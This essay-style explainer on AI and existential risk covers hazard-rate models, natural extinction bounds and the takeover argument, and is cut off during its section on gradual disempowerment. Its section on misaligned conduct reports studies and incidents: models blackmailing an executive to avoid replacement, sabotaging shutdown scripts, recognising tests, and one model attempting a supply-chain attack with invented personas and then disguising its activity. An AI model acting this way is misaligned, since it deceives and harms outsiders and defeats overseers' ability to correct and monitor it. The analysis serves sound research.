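# Machine intelligence and the long-run course of existential risk

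## What does it mean to say that the risk of extinction rises over time?

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. A field of research on it has developed over the past two decades. Researchers in this field often claim that the risk is higher now than it was for most of human history, and that machines more capable than people would raise it further. Testing that claim requires a measure of risk that can change from year to year, and a baseline to compare it with.

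### Extinction, existential catastrophe and machine intelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "existential risk" its usual meaning. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts dangers by how many people they threaten and how badly. A car theft is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and an existential risk is global and terminal. Bostrom excluded a conventional world war, and even a Nazi-style regime that lasted a decade, because humanity could eventually recover. His definition also includes several outcomes that people would live through, such as humanity surviving but never being able to develop further, or an advanced civilisation slowly and irrevocably losing the things people valued.

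Extinction risk is the part of existential risk in which every human dies. Many disasters that would wreck civilisation would not cause extinction. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the possible causes, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) point out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in all the environments people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

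There are two reasons to distinguish extinction risk from existential risk. First, the idea of existential risk depends on a view of humanity's potential, while the idea of extinction does not. Critics cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins object that Bostrom's own picture of a desirable future is a transhumanist one that most people alive would not share. Second, human extinction caused by AI might not be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, which refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", a phrase broad enough to include machines. If AI systems killed everyone and went on to flourish, whether this was an existential catastrophe in his sense would depend on how valuable the machines' future was.

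Machine intelligence here means AI that can do essentially all the mental work people do, at least as well and as cheaply. The definition includes cost because a machine that could replace a scientist only at a thousand times the salary would leave most science in human hands. Superintelligence is a stronger notion, which Bostrom defines as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field (quoted in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on AI and existential safety by Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023). The transition is the period in which machines take over most mental work, including research and decision-making. It can begin well before machine intelligence is complete, since machines may take over one field while people still run others.

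### The hazard rate and the chance of survival

The basic quantity is the hazard rate, written δ(t): the probability per unit of time that an existential catastrophe happens at time t, given that none has happened yet. Let S(t) be the chance of surviving until t, starting from S(0) = 1. Over a short interval dt that chance shrinks by the fraction δ(t)dt, so dS/dt = −δ(t)S(t). Solving the equation gives

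S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ δ(s) ds).

The integral is the cumulative risk, the area under the hazard curve up to t. A larger area means a smaller chance of survival.

Suppose the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and then follows one of three paths.

| Path of the hazard rate | Hazard in year 300 | Survive 100 years | Survive 300 years | Survive 1,000 years | Survive for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1% a year | 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 37% | 0 |
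| Halves every 50 years | 0.0016% | 95% | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Doubles every 50 years | 6.4% | 81% | 1% | practically 0 | 0 |

On the constant path, the cumulative risk after 1,000 years is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, so the probability of surviving that long is exp(−1), or about 0.37. On the halving path, each half-century adds half as much cumulative risk as the one before, so the total never exceeds about 0.072, and the probability of surviving indefinitely is exp(−0.072), or about 0.93. On the doubling path, the cumulative risk reaches about 4.5 within 300 years. During the first century, it is hard to tell the three paths apart just by checking whether civilisation has survived, because it probably would have on all of them.

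These figures also show that "the risk rises" can mean two things. Cumulative risk rises on every path, even the halving one, because the chance that a catastrophe has happened by a given date can only go up as the date gets later. This is true of any danger in any period. The substantial claim is that δ itself has risen, so that a year now is more dangerous than a year in 1800 or in the Stone Age, and that δ will rise again.

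Long survival requires the hazard to fall towards zero, and to fall fast enough. For example, a hazard could start at 0.1% and halve in the first 50 years, then take 100 years to halve again, then 200, and so on. This hazard approaches zero, but each halving period adds the same area under the curve and removes the same 3.4% of the remaining chance of survival. Over an unlimited future that chance falls towards zero, though about 61% would remain after a million years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, show that survival without limit is possible only if the total area under the curve is finite, which roughly means that the world must be on course to become ever safer. They use the formula to study whether faster economic growth raises or lowers that area. The formula also underlies the debate over a "time of perils", a limited period of high risk followed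 by lasting, very low risk.

Nobody can measure δ by counting, since no existential catastrophe has happened. Bostrom takes it to be the best estimate that people can make with the knowledge they have. He therefore counts the first test of an atomic bomb as the first man-made existential risk, because there was some concern at the time that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible, but in his sense the risk was real then. So an estimate of δ can change either because the world has become more dangerous or because people have learned something about a danger that was there all along.

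### The natural baseline

Humanity's survival so far is good evidence about the risk of extinction from natural causes. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used it to set an upper limit on the natural hazard rate. They assumed a constant annual rate μ, so that the chance of surviving t years is exp(−μt), and asked how high μ could be before a survival as long as ours became too unlikely to believe. If the rate were about 1 in 14,000 a year, a species would have roughly one chance in a million of lasting 200,000 years. At 1 in 87,000, it would have one chance in ten. The method doesn't require a list of dangers such as asteroids, volcanoes and plagues, so it also covers natural dangers that nobody has thought of.

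The answer depends on when one starts the clock.

| Track record | Length | Natural extinction rate likely below | Almost certainly below |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, from fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 a year | 1 in 14,000 a year |
| *Homo sapiens*, from an older fossil in Morocco | 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 a year | 1 in 23,000 a year |
| The whole genus *Homo* | 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 a year | 1 in 140,000 a year |

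Later writers often quote only the figure of 1 in 870,000. That figure is based on the longest of the three records, so it assumes that our species has the same extinction rate as earlier members of the genus, several of which died out. All of the figures are upper bounds, and the true rate may be far lower. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the fossil record of other mammals only as a cross-check. The highest mammalian estimate they cite, a median of 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, is well below the upper bounds for *Homo sapiens*.

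Survivorship bias is an obvious worry, because only a species that has survived can look back on its record, so a long record might reflect luck. The same authors modelled this by supposing that early humans had to pass some further step, such as language or science, before anyone could look back. If that step has a constant chance of happening each year, the ceilings on the extinction rate move by less than a factor of two, however rare the step is. Had the extinction rate been very high, the few lucky lineages to pass the step would mostly have passed it early, and would have only a short history to look back on. The correction becomes large only if the step was practically bound to take close to 200,000 years. The authors find this implausible, pointing to art and advanced tools that appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe and western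 Asia.

A more serious limitation is that the bound covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report the risk researcher Seth Baum's caution that a natural shock could interact with fragilities that modern civilisation has and Stone Age bands did not. A new disease can now spread through air travel, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concede the point and calculate that, for a natural disease to carry a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of extinction, modern conditions would have to have multiplied the natural danger by at least 14, or by 870 on the tightest bound. Most of that risk would then be human-made, even if the disease had a natural origin.

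This is why any rise in risk must come from people. There has been no reason for natural hazards to increase, and even their upper limit of 1 in 870,000 a year is only about 1 in 8,700 a century. The starting hazard of 0.1% a year in the example above is 870 times that annual limit.

It is harder to establish whether human-made dangers exceed the ceilings, because their record is so short. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues offer a rough calculation from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war somewhere between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the hazard that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the most cautious natural ceiling. But 1962 was exceptional, and if the same risk is spread over the eight decades since 1945, with no other year counted as dangerous, the average is about 1 in 240,000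 a year. That is above the ceiling of 1 in 870,000 but below both of the ceilings based on 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens*. The figure of one war in a thousand is also an assumption, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. So nuclear weapons alone do not show that human-made risk far exceeds natural risk. That argument depends largely on technologies that are new or do not yet exist. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins consider these plausibly the greatest direct threat, but a record of past survival is almost no help in estimating their risk.

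### State risk and step risk

New technologies add two kinds of risk to the hazard curve. A state risk lasts as long as the world stays in a certain condition. For example, every year that nuclear arsenals exist brings another chance of war, so the cumulative risk grows over time. A step risk, which some economists call a "transition risk", comes from taking a step, such as introducing a new technology, and people incur it once. As far as anyone could tell at the time, the first atomic test carried a step risk, because it might have ignited the atmosphere. That danger was over once the atmosphere did not ignite, but the arsenals that followed created a state risk.

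*State vs. step risk*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, traces the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. A state risk appears as a plateau on a graph of the hazard rate, and a step risk appears as a spike. The survival formula depends on the area under each. A single step with a 5% chance of catastrophe adds about 0.051 to the cumulative risk, as much as 51 years in a state with a hazard of 0.1% a year.

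The difference between state risks and step risks matters for timing. Anyone in a dangerous state has some reason to leave it soon. There is no similar presumption in favor of taking a step quickly, because its danger does not generally depend on how long it takes, and going slowly may or may not make it safer. According to *Superintelligence 27*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, he judged the state risks of waiting without advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of building it.

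The *State vs. step risk* entry infers that most existential risk lies in steps, since natural risks are typically states and human-made risks make up a much larger share of the total. I would not rely on that inference, because nuclear arsenals are a human-made state risk, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat technological danger mainly as a matter of the state a civilisation is in. Machine intelligence could be both kinds of risk, since it could be dangerous to introduce and remain dangerous afterwards.

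### How the idea arose

The idea that machines might decide whether humanity survives predates the terms now used to discuss it. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959), a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War, argued that a machine able to design a better machine would set off an "explosion". People would then hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines, and the result might be Utopia or "the extermination of the human race". He thought it important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

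Good's better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), is more hopeful. It opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." By this he meant a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, including designing machines. It would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, observes that people who quote the passage usually drop the proviso. He also learned from Good's long-time assistant that Good had changed his mind. According to quotations from Barrat's book on a Roanoke College web page, Good came to think that "survival" in his opening sentence should be replaced by "extinction".

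Good was writing about machines, but other writers came to the subject by asking how long a technological civilisation can last. Trammell and Aschenbrenner credit the astronomer Carl Sagan with famously stating the view that humanity is passing through a temporary time of perils. They name the philosopher Derek Parfit, writing in 1984, among those who stressed its implications for anyone concerned with the distant future. If the hazard is high now, it must fall for a long future to be possible.

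Bostrom's 2002 paper brought the two lines of thought together by placing a badly programmed superintelligence on a list of ways in which intelligent life on Earth might end suddenly. The list was ranked roughly by probability, and AI came fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. Burden and colleagues recount that the astronomer Martin Rees, though himself worried about humanity's prospects, placed the leading prophets of runaway machine intelligence at or beyond "the visionary fringe". In their account, the subject then moved from speculation towards more rigorous argument in the 2000s, and *Superintelligence* brought it to a wide audience in 2014. By 2023 many leading technologists had signed an open letter that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, though ÓhÉigeartaigh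 and Higgins note that many research leaders still thought this outcome highly unlikely.

AI has changed a great deal since most of this was written. In 2023 Burden and colleagues described AI systems as mostly narrow, each trained for its own task, with language models as the notable exception. By December 2026 general systems like these were doing original research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes one case in his newsletter. A research system at the start-up Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem open since 2008 about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. The system had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. The company then set the system to work on related open problems,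 and in the process the system improved its own result twice. The definition of machine intelligence above covers essentially all mental work and sets a condition on cost, so these systems do not yet meet it. But new technologies come from research, and machines have begun to do research before they can do all other mental work.

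## Why would machines more capable than people raise the risk of extinction?

The most widely discussed reason to expect machine intelligence to raise the hazard rate is that people could lose control of it. Suppose a company builds a system that can plan and act well enough to run a laboratory or a bank. If the system's goals differ from what people want, it may pursue them by gathering resources and influence until people can no longer take back control. Researchers call the mismatch in goals misalignment and the irreversible loss of control an AI takeover. Much of the danger would come all at once, when people first give real power to systems whose goals they cannot check. AI could also help someone make a pathogen, or people could slowly lose influence as machines replace them, but neither danger requires a machine that seeks power.

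### From gorillas to goals

About a thousand mountain gorillas live in the wild. An adult is far stronger than a person, yet the gorillas' survival depends mostly on what people decide about forests, hunting and tourism. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the worry that if people build machines more intelligent than themselves, human survival may come to depend on those machines in the same way.

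In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which sets out the takeover argument step by step, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith discusses the same comparison with chimpanzees and finds it suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Human power also rests on technology and culture built up over many generations, and one uneducated person alone in a forest might do worse than a chimpanzee. Most importantly, chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, whereas engineers decide a great deal about how they train a machine. The comparison still supports the modest point that greater ability at planning, research and cooperation can give one kind of agent control over another. Human brains are also nowhere near the physical limits of that ability. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times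 a second, while a computer chip runs through about two billion cycles a second.

Whether a machine would use such ability against people depends on its goals. Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A machine could understand human ethics without aiming to follow it, just as a con artist understands trust without intending to honour it.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), does not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2022) make a more precise objection. They argue that the usual case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. It predicts that machines will surpass humanity in general intelligence, which in people includes the ability to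 reflect on a goal and give it up. But it also assumes that intelligence and goals are independent, which is true only of skill at reaching a fixed goal. That narrower skill may still be dangerous enough, since much of research, strategy and hacking consists of reaching fixed goals. Reflection also changes a mind's goal only if the mind already cares about something that counts against that goal.

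Independence is only a claim about what is possible. The goals machines will have depend on how people train them. Engineers adjust billions of numbers in a modern AI system until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing goals into it, and this can go wrong in two ways. First, the score may be a poor measure of what people want. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes a program that OpenAI researchers rewarded for points in a boat-racing game. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, and it outscored human players by about 20% without finishing the race. Second, the score may be right, but the system may learn the wrong goal from it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) describes an agent trained on a game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level.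 When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, because "get the coin" and "go right" had produced the same behaviour, and so the same score, during training.

Today's language models learn from human writing and rarely take a request as literally as the god who granted King Midas his golden touch, an example that Swoboda and colleagues borrow from Russell. This makes the old worry that machines will misread requests less pressing. But a system can understand what its users want and still pursue something else that training rewarded, such as finishing a task regardless of the harm it causes.

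### Why most goals might favour power

A misaligned machine need not be dangerous; a program that wrongly prefers blue wallpaper, for example, is only a nuisance. The thesis of instrumental convergence explains why wrong goals could lead to conflict with people. According to the thesis, agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones: to keep running, to keep their goals unchanged, and to acquire resources and abilities. For instance, a machine has a reason to keep running because it cannot do its job, whatever the job is, once somebody has switched it off.

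Suppose a machine can either let people switch it off, which leads to one future, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. If it ranks the four futures at random, there is a three in four chance that its favourite requires staying on. If staying on let it choose among 99 futures, the chance would be 99%. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, in many environments, keeping options open is best for most possible goals.

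The step from there to a takeover is harder to justify, because machines do not get their goals at random and an agent that avoids being switched off has not necessarily seized anything. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) used decision theory to examine what an agent with random desires would tend to choose. He found some bias towards keeping its desires unchanged and towards having more choices later, but no general bias towards self-preservation, self-improvement or acquiring resources. He concluded that the thesis only weakly supports the prediction of catastrophe. The risk also depends heavily on how ambitious the goal is. A system whose goal is to book one flight gains nothing by controlling an airline, and trying to seize one would be risky.

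The best reply relies on what companies want to build rather than on random goals. They compete to sell systems that pursue difficult aims for weeks with little supervision, and the longer and more open-ended the aim, the more useful money, access and freedom from interruption become. Carlsmith's argument requires only that some of these systems seek power, since one failure might be enough. He thinks such a failure would differ from an ordinary accident. Contamination from a nuclear plant is hard to clean up, but a machine that wanted to keep its power would also try to defeat the people working to contain it.

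### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith turned the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The systems he has in mind outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain by having power over people. These conditions are less demanding than those for machine intelligence.

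| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
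| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and called it highly unstable. In May 2022 he added that his estimate had risen above 10%.

The total is the product of the probabilities, so halving any one of them halves the total. Raising the last premise to 100% would add almost nothing, but raising either of the 40% premises to 100% would multiply the total by 2.5.

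| Change to Carlsmith's figures | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| The systems are certain to be possible | 7.9% |
| The systems are certain to be possible and the incentives certain to be strong | 9.9% |
| The chance that safe systems are much harder to build is 80%, not 40% | 10.3% |
| The chance that power-seeking grows to disempower humanity is 10%, not 40% | 1.3% |
| Every premise has a probability of 95% | 74% |

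The first two premises look much more likely to be true in December 2026 than they did in 2021, now that machines prove open conjectures and companies sell systems that plan and act for hours. Treating both as certain roughly doubles the overall probability. This correction is only approximate, because the evidence that powerful systems have arrived also shows what kind of systems they are, which may raise or lower the probabilities of the later premises.

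People also disagree more broadly about whether to multiply the probabilities at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI will kill everyone, has warned against what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone makes an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages and giving each a moderate probability. People also tend to forget that each probability is conditional on all the earlier stages having happened. Carlsmith anticipated this kind of problem and wrote an appendix on it. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make, because a vivid story in which each event leads naturally to the next can make a long chain of events seem more probable than it is. When the premises are written down, readers at least have to say which one they doubt.

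### The case for near-certainty

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, make the much stronger claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, every human will die. This claim is conditional on somebody building it, so the comparable figure is the product of Carlsmith's probabilities without his first two premises. That product is about 10%, which makes their estimate nearly ten times his.

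They start by noting that engineers grow AI systems through training and do not understand what results. Evolution selected human ancestors for passing on their genes, yet humans enjoy calorie-free sweeteners and use contraception. Similarly, they expect training to produce a mind with strange preferences that matched its trainers' wishes only during training. For almost anything such a mind might want, they argue, keeping people alive and well would not be the best way to get it. They do not claim to know how it would defeat people, just as an amateur cannot predict the moves a chess champion will use to beat him.

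Finally, they argue that the usual way of making technology safe would fail with superintelligence. Engineers learn from explosions and crashes because somebody survives to study them. But methods for controlling a superintelligence can be tested only on systems too weak to take over, so those methods have to work the first time they are used on a system that could.

The comparison with evolution supports part of this, because training can produce preferences that its designers did not intend, as the coin example showed. But engineers can, to some extent, read a system's thoughts, question it and retrain it if it turns out badly, and evolution involved nothing like this. There is also a large gap between a mind that does not want exactly what its makers wanted and one whose wishes leave no room for people. An argument that extinction is nearly certain has to assume that correction during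 training achieves almost nothing in the cases that matter.

### Misaligned conduct in real models

In 2025 most evidence of misaligned conduct came from staged tests. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) put sixteen models in charge of email at a fictional company. The messages revealed that an executive was about to replace the model and that he was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs. The researchers had left it few other ways to avoid replacement, so the figure measures how the model would act in that situation, not how often the situation would arise. In a variant of the test, the model blackmailed him in 55% of runs where it said the situation was real and in under 7% of runs where it said it was being tested.

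In another experiment, described in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models simple mathematics problems and warned them that a script would soon turn off the computer. OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the researchers also told it to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then found that the sabotage disappeared when they made clear in the prompt that the shutdown took priority over the problems. Instrumental convergence predicts that a system will avoid shutdown in order to finish a task, but the drive here was weak, since one clear sentence could remove it.

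In July 2026 a model acted against real people during a cybersecurity exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Several models had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. AISI left them connected to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the exercise in 10 of 122 runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model tried to slip malicious code into a public software project (a supply-chain attack). It researched the project's maintainers, invented several people, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting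 harm.

Nobody had asked Mythos 5 to deceive anyone. Its task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led it to believe that the task had no solution within the rules, but it also misbehaved in runs where it had the instructions it needed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of the model's 43 runs. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic replayed the worst run from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

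During the attack, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated. If it was mistaken, the attack would be little evidence of its goals. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation for the institute in October. They edited the model's working notes to include up to sixteen pieces of information showing that the maintainer was a real outsider, then let the model continue in a simulation. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked directly, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm somebody. It still continued the attack in every run, even with all sixteen. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 runs in 25.

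The model often had bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. It cited a file showing that he used an AI coding assistant, as many programmers do, and sometimes the date, which was 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues listed fifteen invalid arguments of this sort, all favouring the conclusion that allowed the model to go on. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training had rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them complete the task, but they lacked the training details needed to confirm it.

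Several models behave this way. When the researchers replayed the incident, six of the seven models they compared often attacked, even though these models stated when asked that doing so would harm real people. The researchers also built 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, against 8% or less for six other models. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) adds that the model often asked for permission and then treated an automated message as approval.

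Anthropic had found four similar incidents in its own testing. In one, Mythos 5 was trying to publish a malicious software package, which required an email account, and the account required a phone number. Anthropic reports that the model tried to use credentials for payment companies and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. When that failed, it found a free email service and published the package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. This is a small-scale example of instrumental convergence, because no one had given the model a goal that involved money, but money was useful for its task.

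These incidents are strong evidence for part of Carlsmith's third premise. Companies find it hard to build systems that behave well on every input, and they deploy systems that do not. The evidence for his fourth premise is much weaker, because that premise requires over a trillion dollars of damage and these attacks caused very little. The models also did not seem to seek power beyond the exercise. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide anything. In the British incident, the model did disguise its earlier activity and leave messages on a public site that later agents found and used, but it was still trying to solve the exercise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) looked for sabotage of research by four advanced models and confirmed no cases.

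The incidents therefore suggest a different danger from the one Yudkowsky and Soares describe. The model pursued an ordinary assignment too hard, rather than a hidden alien purpose. This danger would still matter in a more powerful system, because a takeover could begin as a means of completing a task. But it might be easier to correct, since the goal came from people and the fault lay in how much harm the system would do to reach it.

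### Would people notice and fix the problem?

Many sceptics accept that AI systems will misbehave but deny that the misbehaviour would ever grow into a takeover. They reject the 40% chance, in the table above, of power-seeking reaching that scale. One version of their argument, which Swoboda and colleagues call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, is that people would have many chances to step in between the first sign of trouble and a catastrophe.

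Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give this view its fullest defence in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations, laws and habits change much more slowly than technology does. They also argue that a system, however intelligent, has power only if people give it access to things that matter, and that a business will not hand over important decisions to a system that has failed at minor ones. A machine that followed its instructions with no common sense would therefore reveal the fault long before it controlled anything important. Narayanan and Kapoor would keep control with familiar methods from computer security and safety engineering, such as audits, limits on access and automatic cut-offs. They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative, and prefer measures that make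 society resilient whether or not it is real.

The July incident gives them some support. A human reviewer stopped the malicious code, and the institute contained the incident within about an hour of an alarm from routine security monitoring. Later Anthropic models also attack less, and one of them, Opus 5.5, did not attack at all in Järviniemi and colleagues' tests. Anthropic found that extra alignment training reduced biased reasoning.

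But several checkpoints failed first. The unsanctioned activity had begun three days before the alarm. The institute had allowed internet access in its tests when models were weaker, and it admits it did not revisit that decision quickly enough. Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misconduct this serious. One of the company's four incidents dated from January but came to light only in August. Anthropic at first attributed the other three mainly to operational failures, but later withdrew that judgement. One type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the worst incident because the reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated.

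Progress is also becoming harder to measure. Mythos 5 considered whether it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. The newer Anthropic models behaved better but suspected a test much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether these models had better values or had learned to recognise the test. People fix the problems they notice, but training against a visible fault can also teach a system when not to show it.

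Another weakness of the argument from slow adoption is that it fits AI laboratories less well than hospitals and banks. Laboratories use their newest models before anyone else and give them unusual freedom. UK AISI concludes from its own case that harm can come from capable agents working inside a laboratory or another privileged setting, as well as from misuse of public products. A system that does much of a laboratory's research would have access to computers, code and its own successors even if the rest of the economy adopted AI slowly.

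Yudkowsky and Soares would add that every failure corrected so far involved a system too weak to resist correction. This is true, but how much it matters depends on how suddenly systems become able to resist. If abilities jump from harmless to overwhelming, people will have little relevant experience when they first face a system they cannot correct. If abilities grow steadily, there should be earlier failures that alarm governments but are survivable. Carlsmith's argument does not require a sudden jump, but it does require people to keep deploying such systems after an accident costing a trillion dollars. The main reason to think they might is competition between companies and countries.

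### From takeover to extinction

Even a successful takeover might not kill everyone. Carlsmith's argument ends with humanity permanently disempowered, which he counts as an existential catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues describe his scenarios as ultimately leading to extinction, but he doesn't claim in any of his six premises that anyone dies. Estimating the chance of extinction therefore requires a seventh probability, that everyone dies if machines take over.

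A misaligned machine might kill people to stop them from switching it off or building a rival, and a fight for control could involve the most destructive weapons available. Later, people might also die as a side effect of what the machine was building. An industry that grew without regard for humans could take the farmland, pollute the air or heat the planet beyond what the human body can survive. Most disasters would leave survivors somewhere, but an industry that kept expanding would eventually reach them, and a machine that saw them as a threat could search for them.

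Such a machine would also have reasons to let people live. At first it would depend on human workers to run power stations and chip factories, and if it killed everyone before it had robots to replace them, it would soon lose its electricity. Once it was secure, disarmed people would pose little danger to it. If it could expand into space, it could also leave the Earth alone and give up very little energy, because the Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that even a very slight concern for people might therefore be enough to save them, and a system trained on human writing and rewarded for being helpful could well have acquired some.

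In a 2024 essay, Yudkowsky replied to the point about sunlight by comparing the machine to Bernard Arnault, one of the world's richest men. The same fraction of Arnault's fortune was about $77, and he does not give $77 to everyone who asks. A machine would likewise need a reason to leave people their sunlight, even if it lost little by doing so. This answers anyone who argues only that the loss would be small. It is less effective against Christiano, who supposes that the machine does care a little. His argument has a different gap, because slight concern might protect people once the machine was secure but might not outweigh the advantage of a quick and lethal victory while the outcome was still in doubt.

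Nobody has a good way to measure the probability that a takeover would kill everyone. Carlsmith's first five premises give a 5.4% chance of takeover by 2070. If half of all takeovers killed everyone, the chance of extinction from takeover would be 2.7%, and if one in ten did, it would be about 0.5%. Yudkowsky and Soares treat takeover and extinction as practically the same event, so their estimate for extinction is almost as high as their estimate for takeover.

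We can learn little about this figure from how present models behave. The closest thing to evidence comes from an extreme scenario in *Agentic Misalignment*, where an executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in an overheating server room. Most of the models tested cancelled the emergency call that would have saved him. But the researchers had built the scenario to make this tempting, and we can infer little about the fate of billions from the death of one fictional man. Mythos 5 showed no hostility to the maintainer it deceived. In about half or more of the runs in which it and the other models attacked, their written reasoning never mentioned harm to real people.

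## Could people lose control of the future without a hostile takeover?

An AI takeover requires machines that seek power against people's wishes. But people might also lose control of the future by handing over decisions, one at a time, to machines that do what their users ask. Researchers call this slow loss of human influence gradual disempowerment. If the danger is real, making each machine obedient would not be enough to remove it.

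### Growth, wages and goals

Paul Christiano described the main worry in a 2014 essay on three impacts of machine intelligence. He expected economic growth to speed up at least tenfold, wages to fall very far, and human values to stop being the only goals that shape the future.

Growth would speed up partly because machines would take over research. If a year of human effort halves the cost of doing some task by computer, and machines then take over the work of improving it, the next halving might take six months and the one after that three. Christiano thought the real process would be messier because progress gets harder, but he expected it to slow down only when machines were far beyond human level. Robots could also build more robots, so economic growth would no longer be limited by human population growth. Growth has sped up before. Around 10,000 years ago, the world economy took more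 than 1,500 years to double, compared with about 150 years in the 17th century and about 15 in the 20th.

Machines can raise the pay of the people who work with them, but wages would fall once machines could do every job as well as a person. Christiano compared workers to horses, which were useful alongside carriages until engines replaced them. Most people would stop working, but they could still be rich, mainly from owning some of the machines.

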